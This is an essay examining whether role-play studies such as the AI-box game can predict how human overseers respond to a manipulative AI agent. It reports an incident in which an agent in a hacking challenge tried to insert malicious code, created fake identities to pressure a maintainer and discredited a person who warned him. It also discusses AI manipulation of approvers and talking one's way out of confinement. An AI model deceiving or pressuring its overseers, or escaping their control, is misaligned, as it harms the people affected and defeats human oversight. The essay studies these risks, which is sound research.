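# Can role-play experiments tell us how humans would respond to a manipulative AI?

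## What an experiment on AI manipulation would have to show

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, and firms that use them often have a person approve the riskier steps. For example, an agent that maintains a software company's code might ask an employee for permission to copy a customer database to an outside server. The agent cannot finish its task without her approval, but it can keep writing to her for as long as she keeps reading. Much of the evidence on how people in her position would respond to manipulation comes from people who acted out the situation or said what they would do in it. How much we can rely on that evidence depends on what manipulation is, what would count as a failure by the employee, and whether the claim is that such failures can happen or that they happen at a certain rate.

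### Manipulation and its neighbours

The agent could seek approval honestly by explaining that the server belongs to the customer, attaching the customer's written order and suggesting that she ring the customer to check. This is rational persuasion, and it succeeds only if the evidence still convinces her after she examines it. The agent could also tell her, falsely, that her manager has already agreed, or remark that everyone in the office remembers who held up the last delivery. Or it could threaten to wipe the database unless she approves.

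*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, as a special case, so the lie about the manager is manipulation. The remark about the office is manipulation even if it is true, because it plays on her fear of disapproval and has no bearing on whether the copy is safe. The threat is coercion, since it forcibly narrows her choices. Unlike manipulation, rational persuasion gives a person good evidence to reason with.

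Philosophers have found it hard to separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to all of them. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their targets usually notice and still call manipulative. One that requires trickery excludes peer pressure, and one that counts every non-rational influence includes a graphic warning about smoking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

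Suppose an AI agent seeking an employee's approval tells her, truthfully, that a refusal will delay a hospital's new booking system. One researcher might classify the message as information and another as an appeal to guilt, so they need to agree beforehand on which messages count as manipulation. They also need to keep the messages, because the employee's approval alone does not show what kind of influence produced it.

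### Oversight and how it fails

Oversight means that a person checks, approves, refuses or stops what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two activities, monitoring and intervening, and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of relying on a machine's output), interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the human must be able to override the system, and that merely being present does not satisfy the article. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group of systems and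 to August 2028 for another.

The employee might fail at this task through a wrong approval, agreeing to a request that she thinks is harmless but would have refused had she understood it. She might miss a warning, such as a line in the log showing that nobody at the company knows the outside server. Or she might make a knowing release, handing over the database out of pity or in return for a promise, even though she understands that the agent should not have it. Knowing release is the failure at issue in the AI-box game, in which one player plays a confined AI and another, the gatekeeper, decides whether to let it out.

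These failures should be kept separate because they have different causes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A wrong approval or a missed warning is roughly a lapse of epistemic access, because the employee lacked the relevant facts or did not take them in. A knowing release is a lapse of self-control or of intention. Causal power is mostly a matter for engineers, since the employee's state of mind makes no difference if the refuse button does nothing. Someone who overlooks half the warnings on her screen may still refuse to ignore the ones she sees, so an experiment on her attention would reveal little about her resolve.

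Such failures can also happen without a manipulator. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. People can also make the opposite error of refusing what is safe. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as intervening on faulty outputs while trusting a system that works well. If every request in an experiment is dangerous, a participant who refuses everything without reading it will look like a perfect overseer.

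### Why nobody can simply stage the event

The most direct test would be to use a manipulative system on the employee at work and count her approvals. But if the manipulation worked, the customer's data would really be gone. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in experiments on people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites ethical concerns as one reason realistic evaluation of manipulation is difficult.

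Researchers in Zurich came fairly close to testing real manipulation when they covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) puts their success at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model, GPT-4o, had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated its written arguments. Linch calls the covert study unethical and, partly for that reason, more like real misuse. However, the gap is weak evidence of what realism adds, because the covert study counted changed minds while the OpenAI test collected ratings. The forum's users had also come to argue, and none of them had a duty to say no.

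Sometimes the event happens without anyone planning it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case the agent, which ran on the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used a separate account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code, according to the institute's account in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). This case is close to the employee's, but it is a single case with nothing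 to compare it to.

A further obstacle is that the AI system people fear may not exist yet, though this is less clear than it was. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts. But the researchers attribute this advantage to how quickly the systems deploy large amounts of information, which need not involve manipulation. Changing someone's opinion is also easier than getting a trained overseer to release something she has been ordered to hold back. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI systems were somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, including deception.

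Researchers who want to study a manipulator stronger than any present system have to use a weaker stand-in, which can be a human player, a script, or a current model. If the stand-in gets the employee's approval, a stronger manipulator presumably could too, but if it fails, we can conclude little about whether a stronger one would.

### What the participant believes

Given these limits, researchers can include the employee in a study in several ways, which differ in what she does and what she believes is real.

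Researchers can describe the agent's request and messages to a participant on paper and ask what she or a colleague would do. Psychologists call this method non-active role-play. It is cheap and harms nobody, but the agent never actually tries to manipulate her. She reads that it flattered her for an hour without experiencing the flattery, so her answer is a prediction of how she would act.

In active role-play, the participant acts out a situation she knows is not real. She sits at a screen and exchanges messages with someone playing the agent until she presses one of the two buttons. The messages now reach her directly, and she may become tired, curious or annoyed. She also knows that there is no customer and that an approval will harm nobody.

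In a deception experiment, researchers hide from the participant that her decisions have no real consequences. For example, they might tell her that she is trying out a new approval tool on a live customer system, then explain afterwards that the database was a dummy. If she believes the story, she makes her decisions thinking the consequences are real. Akbulut and colleagues used this method when they invited participants to donate part of a bonus to a non-profit that did not exist.

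Participants in a real study can be right about some parts of it and wrong about others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and answered its requests for permission. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, though approving it did nothing. The testers knew that they were being evaluated and that the code was not their own. They did not know which behaviour the study measured, or that the dangerous command was fake. The experiment deceived them about that request, but they were right that the stakes were low.

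### Existence, rate and comparison

How much this artificiality matters depends on the claim. An existence claim holds that something can happen at least once, for example that someone can talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing a confined AI. One genuine case establishes it, even if the participant is not typical. There must be good evidence that the release took place, that the gatekeeper meant it, and that the conversation caused it, rather than, for example, a private payment or a wish to liven up the experiment. Repeated refusals do not refute an existence claim, though they may be a reason to doubt that the event is common. The incident of July 2026 establishes that an AI agent can set out to deceive a real person who checks code, but not that the deception works, since the maintainer refused.

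A rate claim concerns how often something happens in a given population and setting. For example, Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The reliability of such a claim depends on how many people took part, who they were and what they thought was at stake. Engineers guarding their own production systems might catch more because they have more to lose, or fewer because the prompts have become routine. Anthropic published the figure in support of replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had some interest in a low one. The experiment's setting must also resemble the one the rate is supposed to describe, and for persuasion by AI that resemblance is in doubt. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not turned up in the world, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*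 (King, 2026) attaches a similar caution to Google DeepMind's own manipulation study.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some theoretical reasons why manipulation might be harder outside the laboratory, but not all of them apply to the employee. One is the cost of getting a message in front of people, which the agent avoids because reading its messages is her job. Another is that being wrong has worse consequences in real life. This applies to her, and should make her harder to manipulate than a participant with nothing at risk. A third is exposure to competing views, which depends on whether she can ask a colleague before she answers. The rate measured in a laboratory could therefore be too high or too low.

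A comparison claim holds that changing one condition raises or lowers how often something happens. For example, people in Anthropic's test blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Supporting such a claim requires groups that differ in that one condition and in nothing else that matters, which researchers usually achieve through random assignment. If the dangerous command was placed at random, the long run of prompts probably caused the drop. If it wasn't, part of the drop might be due to fast clickers, who reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Artificiality is less of a problem for comparison claims than for rate claims, provided it affects both groups equally. It might not, because a participant who knows the danger is unreal might ignore a threat that would frighten her at work, yet respond to an honest argument much as she would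 there.

The claim that manipulation makes overseers fail more often also requires a comparison. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands with no one pressing them, so a count of the employee's wrong approvals under manipulation means little without a count of those she would give to a bare request. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that providing plenty of information is quite persuasive. To separate this effect from manipulation, an experimenter would need another group in which the agent makes the same request and argues for it honestly.

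## The AI-box game and its record

The best-known attempt to act out a confrontation with a manipulative AI is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002, when he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Some of the people he argued with proposed keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that a transhuman AI, one far more intelligent than any person, would talk the programmers into releasing it. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list on 6 July, presented the dispute as a short dialogue. One speaker insists that he could always say no, whatever the AI said. The other offers to play the AI himself and to pay ten dollars if he fails to get out.

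### The claim and the set-up

Yudkowsky claimed that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". His opponents claimed that, once they had made up their minds, they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them. Yudkowsky included both statements in the rules he published for later players. The game tests his opponents' confidence in themselves. It cannot test his claim directly, because no transhuman AI takes part. The day after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the point was to show that his opponents were wrong. If an ordinary human can persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out after he said nothing could, the gatekeeper has little basis left for predicting how he would respond to a much stronger persuader.

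The AI player and the gatekeeper meet in a private text channel and talk for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays him a small sum agreed on beforehand. Afterwards they report only the outcome, unless both consent to share more.

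The gatekeeper knows throughout that there is no AI, which makes the game a form of active role-play. Yudkowsky preferred to reserve the word "roleplaying" for games in which both sides should have a fair chance. He wrote that in his experiment, it would have been an acceptable result if the AI player had no chance of winning. The gatekeeper also does less acting than "roleplaying" suggests. In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008) described playing the AI and losing, and told a reader that gatekeepers play themselves and only have to treat the other player as an AI.

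### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played his first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, for ten dollars, and his second in July against David McFadzean, for twenty. Both let him out. McFadzean already knew that Russell had done so and still thought nothing would persuade him to do the same.

Yudkowsky described his later games in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. He accepted three of the challenges after checking that the people could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he disliked what losing brought out in him.

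Three releases in five games is a rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more releases in five games would still happen about one time in forty, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. This calculation assumes that the chance of release was the same in every game, which is doubtful given how much the games differed.

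Both games played for small amounts of money ended in release, compared with one of the three played for large amounts. Chance could easily have produced this difference, so it doesn't establish that gatekeepers resist more when they have more money at stake. Suppose that the stakes had no effect, and that three of the five games were going to end in release anyway. There are ten ways to pick which two games are played for small stakes, and in three of those ten, both games end in release. This split would therefore arise by chance 3 times in 10.

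Other things changed along with the money. Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and who said they could not imagine being persuaded. He thought the later gatekeepers were just curious and not sincerely convinced of this. That could have pushed the results either way, since a less confident gatekeeper might be persuaded more easily but might also prepare more carefully. Yudkowsky also now had thousands of dollars to win, and he admits that the money tempted him.

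Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who lost the third game, later said he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He suspected that the next two gatekeepers, Russell Wallace and D. Alex, were less indifferent. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful motive from outside the game, whether money or status, and had accepted the last two challenges because beating Shulman made him overconfident. If Shulman is right, the one release at large stakes came from someone who did not care much about them, and the case for an effect of motivation is a little stronger than the count alone would make it. However, he gave this explanation after losing, when he had some reason to say he had not really been trying to win.

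### Later games

Other people took up the game, many of them users of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, after an earlier loss. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper he persuaded, had wanted to play out of curiosity about what argument could work. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, though it had felt like more than a momentary lapse.

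One win could have been luck, so Tuxedage played again in 2013 against the two people who offered the most money. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that each paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if Tuxedage had got out. He lost both games. Beforehand, one gatekeeper, Alexei, had put Tuxedage's chances at 2%, and the other, who stayed anonymous, had put them below 1%. Tuxedage had put them at 90% and 85%. If his estimates had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games (0.10 × 0.15), so he was almost certainly too confident. After Alexei and Tuxedage had made their forecasts, Alexei got the rules changed to give the gatekeeper control over the facts of the imagined world, but Tuxedage thought this had only slightly reduced his odds and refused to use it as an excuse.

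The winning gatekeepers' conclusions are harder to interpret. Alexei wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times, and that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. When asked about Tuxedage's chances against an average person, Alexei said 80% and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90%. But Tuxedage had won only one of the four games he had played as the AI by then. Tuxedage wondered whether he was good at the game but had played in poor circumstances, or had won once by luck and then impressed two people who needed to feel that their money was well spent.

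*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game in which the Gatekeeper released the AI. Datawitch, a software engineer, reports having "played to win" and had expected to beat a housemate called Ra easily, but gave in after a conversation that ran well past the two-hour minimum. They played for no money, because twenty dollars meant nothing to Datawitch and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. They did not announce the game publicly in advance, although Datawitch told a few friends and agreed with Ra to write about it afterwards.

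The longest series is also the least documented. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin ran 26 games and, like Yudkowsky, got out in many but not all of them. Corwin approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him, and Corwin set no time limit. This avoids relying on people who seek out the challenge, but it lets the AI player choose whom to face and continue for as long as the other person will stay. Pooling his games with Yudkowsky's would give a larger sample, but it would be unclear what the combined success rate measured.

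### The games that go unreported

A gatekeeper who wins by saying no for two hours has little to write about. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* both report gatekeeper victories, but the losing AI player wrote each of them. In the first case, the gatekeeper had found the game too uninteresting to contribute even a summary. Below Datawitch's account, several readers mentioned that they had once won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease" in about 2015. One wondered whether people don't report games that they "predictably" won.

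Selective reporting can greatly inflate the AI player's apparent success rate. In an invented example, 20 of 400 games (5%) end in release, and players write up 80% of the releases but only 5% of the gatekeeper's victories. Readers then find 16 reports of release and 19 of refusal, so the AI player seems to win 46% of the time, about nine times the true rate. Nobody knows the real numbers, but *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success at about half the time. It also doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of real custody in a few hours. The doubt is reasonable, and one explanation for the mismatch is that the figure of one half was never a reliable estimate even for the game.

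Academic summaries have also understated Yudkowsky's losses. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites his success against gatekeepers who had money to lose and adds that others replicated it, but does not mention in that passage that he lost two games. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says he was "often" able to convince the gatekeepers. Neither statement is exactly false, but a reader who knew only these summaries would not guess that he lost two of the three games with the most money at stake.

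### What secrecy hides

Selective reporting distorts a claim about how often an outcome occurs, but it doesn't weaken a claim that the outcome has occurred at least once. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the second kind of claim, because it hides much of the evidence that would show a case is genuine.

Yudkowsky explained the secrecy on 9 July 2002, saying that people who read a transcript would say it would not have convinced them, and so talk themselves into believing that it could not happen to them. This argument has some merit, because a transcript shows what moved one gatekeeper, and another gatekeeper would have had a different conversation. Secrecy also affects what people are willing to say. One of the two players in Datawitch's game defended the rule, saying the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who expected publication might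 also hold out mainly to avoid being known as the person who gave in.

The rules provide some evidence that a release took place, because the gatekeeper has to announce it publicly, but almost none that the conversation caused it. Yudkowsky says that he did not bribe anyone and that there was no special trick, but outsiders cannot check. A LessWrong commenter raised the subtler possibility that an AI player could persuade the gatekeeper that a reported release would do good by drawing attention to the danger of AI. The gatekeeper would then have made a sincere decision because of the conversation, but the decision would be about publicity.

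A third party can fill part of this gap by reading the log privately. One reader confirmed from the log of Tuxedage's win that the game followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's game. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted reader also report whether the gatekeeper had been bribed and whether he gave in to spread the word about AI safety. This seems a good idea, although a gatekeeper's private motive for giving in may not be clear from the log. A few full transcripts are public, but they appear to come from games that the gatekeeper won.

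Yudkowsky sometimes called the game an experiment, but he wrote on his page of rules that its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He left readers to decide whether such evidence is better than none.

### From a human player to a stronger AI

People who cite the game are seldom interested in what one human can do to another over a chat channel. They argue that if a human can talk his way out, a stronger AI can too. For that to follow from a reported release, four things have to be true:

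1. The gatekeeper was trying to keep the AI in.
2. Letting go in a game is the same kind of decision as letting go in earnest.
3. A stronger persuader would do at least as well as the human player did.
4. The safeguards around a real AI would be no better than those in the game.

If all four premises hold, a single release is enough, and it hardly matters how many games the AI players lost. Selective reporting therefore weakens the argument much less than it would weaken a claim about a rate. But the argument depends on every premise. Social psychologists have argued for decades over whether acting a part is enough like believing in it. The safeguards are partly up to the company, which could require two people to approve a release or let the overseer wait a day before deciding. The premises about the gatekeepers' effort and a stronger persuader's advantage can be checked against the game's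 record and some newer experiments.

### Were the gatekeepers trying?

Doubts about this began within two days of the announcement, when Hal Finney (2002), replying to *AI-Box Experiments*, asked why the gatekeepers wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question them in public beforehand and suggest reasons for refusing, so that everyone could see how committed they were and a change of mind would be much more impressive. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page as a reader's recommendation, but the two games he had announced were already over.

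Ten dollars is a weak incentive to keep the AI in the box. Most adults would give up that much for an interesting evening, and a gatekeeper might have other reasons to let the AI out, such as curiosity, sympathy with the other player, or a wish to see people take AI risk more seriously. Pride is a reason to keep the AI in. It might be a strong motive for someone like McFadzean, who had said publicly that nothing would persuade him, but we don't know how strong it was.

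The later accounts are more informative, and they give the premise little support. Shulman says he tried to be indifferent. SoundLogic was curious. Tuxedage says he had expected his gatekeepers to care more about a learning experience than about winning, and he partly blamed this mistake for one of his defeats. Datawitch is the clearest case of a gatekeeper who reports trying to win and still gave in, though only pride was at stake and the opponent was a friend.

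Across Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's games, five had stakes of hundreds or thousands of dollars, and only Shulman's ended in release. Five games are too few to show that motivated gatekeepers are safe. The money may also have mattered less than its size suggests. In Tuxedage's game with Alexei, for example, any winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's institute, which a gatekeeper worried about AI might have been happy to support. But there is no good evidence that any gatekeeper who released the AI in these two series had a strong outside reason to refuse.

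A better test would be easy to arrange. After Datawitch's account appeared, one reader offered to play as gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, but predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player would profit on average by winning more than one game in eleven. If skilled players kept turning down such bets, it would suggest that they do not expect to beat a motivated gatekeeper even that often, although some might refuse because they cannot afford to lose $1,000 or find the game unpleasant.

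The releases would still be relevant to AI oversight even if the gatekeepers were weakly motivated, because an employee who approves an AI agent's requests all day may care about each one no more than Shulman cared about his bet. The record supports the narrower conclusion that a person with only a mild reason to refuse can sometimes be persuaded. The speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue was making a claim about people who are determined to refuse, and the game has produced very little evidence about them.

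### Would a stronger persuader do at least as well?

The argument for this premise is that a system that can write anything a human player could, and is better at judging what will work, should do no worse than the human. It could also have more time. Datawitch's game took about four hours, and Datawitch pointed out that a real gatekeeper might face the AI for a full shift every day. Repetition matters a great deal if a release cannot be undone. If each conversation carries an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations is about 63%.

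Recent experiments, including those of Hackenburg and colleagues, already show AI systems out-arguing expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which each participant was randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message during the conversation. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes a study in which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. The false answers matter because a system that did well only when it was right would be a poor model of a manipulator. Still, neither task is as hard as getting a gatekeeper to break a resolution.

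The simple case also depends on a message working equally well whoever sends it. In the game, the gatekeeper knows that a human being is typing. An appeal may succeed partly because the gatekeeper likes the other player, feels that two hours of effort deserve a reward, or shares the player's hope of making a point about AI. The same words from a machine might have no effect. The persuasion experiments cannot settle this, because the participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI, whereas someone guarding a confined AI would know that an AI was writing to her.

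She might also know that the AI was an exceptional persuader, which ought to make her trust its arguments less. If it could make a false case for its release sound as good as a true one, she couldn't judge whether it was safe by how good its case sounded. Someone who kept this in mind could refuse however persuasive she found the AI, and a more capable AI might then do no better than a clumsy one. But it's unclear whether people can keep this in mind for hours. Gatekeepers in the game were also free to refuse whatever they heard, and they had accepted rules that allowed the AI player to lie, but some of them still let him out.

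## Whether acting a part can replace believing in it

Anyone who uses the AI-box game to predict how people would respond to a real confined AI assumes that releasing the AI in a game is the same kind of decision as releasing a real one. Social psychologists began debating a more general version of this assumption in the late 1960s, when some of them proposed that experimenters stop tricking participants into believing a situation was real and ask them to act it out instead.

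### An alternative to deception

In a typical conformity experiment, a participant judges the lengths of lines after several other people have given the same wrong answer. She thinks they are volunteers like her, but they work for the experimenter, who wants to know whether she will go along with them. Social psychologists relied heavily on such tricks. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, report that in one of the field's two leading journals, about half the articles in 1965 and 73% in 1978 involved deception.

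Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, objected to the routine use of deception in experiments. He accepted that many significant problems probably could not be studied without it, but he thought psychologists were training students who knew no other way to run an experiment. He also expected participants to learn to distrust experimenters, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes" (quoted in Hertwig and Ortmann).

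Kelman suggested role-play as an alternative to deception, with the experimenter telling participants what is make-believe and asking them to cooperate. Geller (1975), in *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience*, a dissertation that reviews the early debate, credits him with prompting the first studies that did this. Kelman (1972), in *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, later described three forms of role-play. Participants might play subjects in a standard experiment whose tricks they already know, take a real-life role such as that of a political leader, or play a structured game like Monopoly, which can absorb them even though they know it is only a game. The AI-box game combines the last two, since the gatekeeper has a job as well as an opponent, rules and a way to win.

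### The objection from self-prediction

In 1969 the psychologist Jonathan Freedman published the best-known attack on the proposal. He argued that role-players report what they think they would do, and that people are often wrong about this. If so, researchers who run role-play studies collect beliefs about behaviour and mistake them for behaviour. Freedman wrote that role-play "under most circumstances constitutes a return to the prescientific days", when people relied on intuition and consensus instead of data.

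The second premise is hard to deny. If an experimenter describes the line-judging task to a class and asks who would repeat an obviously wrong answer, few students are likely to raise their hands. People tend to overstate how likely they are to do what is socially desirable, and most of us would like to think we can stand up to a crowd. Geller mentions, for example, that neither Yale students nor psychiatrists could predict the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks.

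Freedman's second argument would apply even if role-players did more than guess. If an acted experiment and a deceptive one give the same result, we know that they agree only because somebody ran the deceptive one. To rely on role-play without such a check, we would need a well-supported theory of when the two methods agree, and Freedman did not expect one soon. Geller thought this short-sighted, and replied that we need a theory relating role-play to reality, not to another laboratory method. That is a fair correction, but nobody had that theory either. Deceptive experiments face the same difficulty, because they also imitate life outside the laboratory, and the people who run them have to explain why their results should hold there.

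### Acting and predicting

Defenders of role-play rejected Freedman's first premise. Don Mixon, who ran acted versions of Milgram's experiment, distinguished active role-play from the non-active kind, in which participants only imagine a situation and predict what would happen. In *Role Playing*, a critical review of the dispute, Movahedi (1977) notes that both camps had given up on the non-active kind as an experimental method. He counts Freedman among the critics who did so, and Mixon among the advocates, along with Forward, Canter and Kirsch, who defended role-play in a 1976 article. The advocates wanted to replace deception with active role-play, and Freedman had little to say about that. According to Geller, Freedman imagined a study in which participants go through the whole procedure with all its props, knowing which parts are false, but he knew of no one who had run one.

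Acting exposes people to things they leave out when they predict their own behavior. Someone acting in the line-judging experiment knows that the others have been told to give wrong answers. She still has to contradict five people aloud while they look at her, and she may find this more unpleasant than she expected. If she gives in, the experimenter has recorded something she did, and this may surprise her.

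Some evidence suggests that taking a role changes what people do. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) cites a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who had the same data made substantially different forecasts depending on the role they were given. It also describes how high-ranking American officers acted out a plan to bomb North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would not achieve its aims. The president chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. But a single successful forecast, retold after the event, is weak evidence, and the officers might have reached the same conclusion just by discussing the plan. The 1961 experiment is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the roles brought people's forecasts closer to those of someone who really held the job.

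Mixon also had a theory of why acting should work. As Geller explains it, Mixon compared social behaviour to a game. The rules fix what a player in a given role does, and the player's "performance" is how he or she does it. In chess, anyone who knows the rules moves a bishop diagonally, whether or not there is a prize, but some people play much better than others. If people go along with a group mainly because of a rule against contradicting strangers, an actor who knows the rule should go along too. Researchers could then change the role or the rules and see how the behaviour changed, without tricking anybody.

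The defenders' other reply was that deceived participants are also playing a part. A woman who believes that the other people judging lines are volunteers still knows that she is in an experiment. She may try to be a good subject and help the experimenter by doing what he seems to want. Mixon argued that the subject of an experiment cannot avoid playing a role. On this view, psychologists were choosing between role-players who had been told the truth and role-players who had been deceived.

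This reply is correct but incomplete, because a person can play a part and still hold a belief. Even if the deceived woman is eager to help, she thinks that five people sincerely see the lines differently, which gives her a reason to doubt her own eyes. The actor has no such reason, because she knows why the others gave their answers. If people conform partly because they take others' answers as evidence, acting removes one of the causes under study.

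### Catching people off guard

Joel Cooper answered Forward and his colleagues in the same journal in 1976. *Lying in the Laboratory* (Bassett, Basinger and Livermore, 1982) cites him for the claim that deception gives a laboratory situation more impact, and Hertwig and Ortmann cite him for the claim that researchers can study some socially relevant behaviour only by catching people off guard. Someone who knows that an experiment is about conformity might deliberately disagree to avoid looking weak. Kelman had similarly conceded that participatory methods do not suit phenomena that tend to disappear once people know they are being observed. Cooper still saw uses for role-play. *Deception in psychological research* (Kimmel, 2011) refers to him in describing it as an aid to developing theories, generating hypotheses and testing in advance how a deception might affect participants.

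Both sides defined "impact" using a distinction that Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith drew in 1968. A study has experimental realism if the situation seems real to participants, involves and affects them, and makes them take it seriously. It has mundane realism if its events are likely to happen outside the laboratory. A study can have mundane realism without experimental realism, because much of ordinary life is boring. An exact copy of an office worker's approval screen, showing one harmless request after another, would have a great deal of mundane realism but might not hold a participant's attention.

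Bassett and colleagues describe an extreme example of experimental realism, a 1962 study by Berkun and others. The researchers made soldiers believe that misdirected artillery shells were about to kill them, and that they could escape only by repairing a faulty radio and calling for help. Someone told that there were no shells probably could not have shown how well people repair radios when they expect to die. But it also seems hard to justify doing this to anyone.

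Aronson and Carlsmith's term "experimental realism" covers several things that role-play can separate, including involvement in a situation and belief that it is real. A person may be involved enough to tremble or laugh nervously without believing the situation is real, as film audiences do. So both sides could be right when a defender of role-play cited sweating, agitated actors as proof of experimental realism and a critic replied that the actors knew they were pretending.

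### Why involvement is not enough

Movahedi thought both camps were arguing about the wrong thing. He agreed with the defenders that actors get involved, and added that students usually find role-play more exciting than an ordinary experiment, but he denied that this settled anything. An experiment tests a theory only if it creates the conditions the theory is about, and participants can be absorbed, tense or angry for reasons unrelated to those conditions. For example, the theory that people give in because they fear punishment cannot be tested on a participant who is absorbed in the role but merely enjoying herself.

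This is a problem for experiments that use deception too. Milgram interpreted his participants' behaviour as obedience to authority, while other psychologists interpreted it as the cooperation that volunteers show in most experiments. Movahedi pointed out that Milgram had only seen people press levers, and Mixon had only seen people act as though they were pressing them. Both then called the behaviour "obedience". If deceived participants might have been playing the role of a subject, Mixon's might equally have been playing the role of an actor, and we cannot learn which description is correct just by abandoning deception.

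Movahedi also argued against Mixon that the rules of a role may differ from the rules of acting it. A night guard at a warehouse is supposed to keep people out, but an actor playing one is supposed to give a convincing performance and perhaps to let the scene develop. An actor who follows his own rules perfectly might therefore open the gate when a guard would not. He further complained that if everything a person does counts as playing a role, saying that someone is playing a role tells us nothing about what she is doing.

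Researchers cannot assign some conditions at all. Stanley Schachter had studied the desire for company in anxious people who were firstborn or only children. Movahedi observed that it would make no sense to test Schachter's hypothesis by telling half of a group to act as firstborns, because any effect of birth order develops over years of family life. The actors would only show what they think firstborns are like. The same applies to a woman who has approved an AI agent's requests for six months and found every one harmless. A researcher can tell a participant to trust the agent as much as she does, but the instruction will not give the participant her habit of approving its requests.

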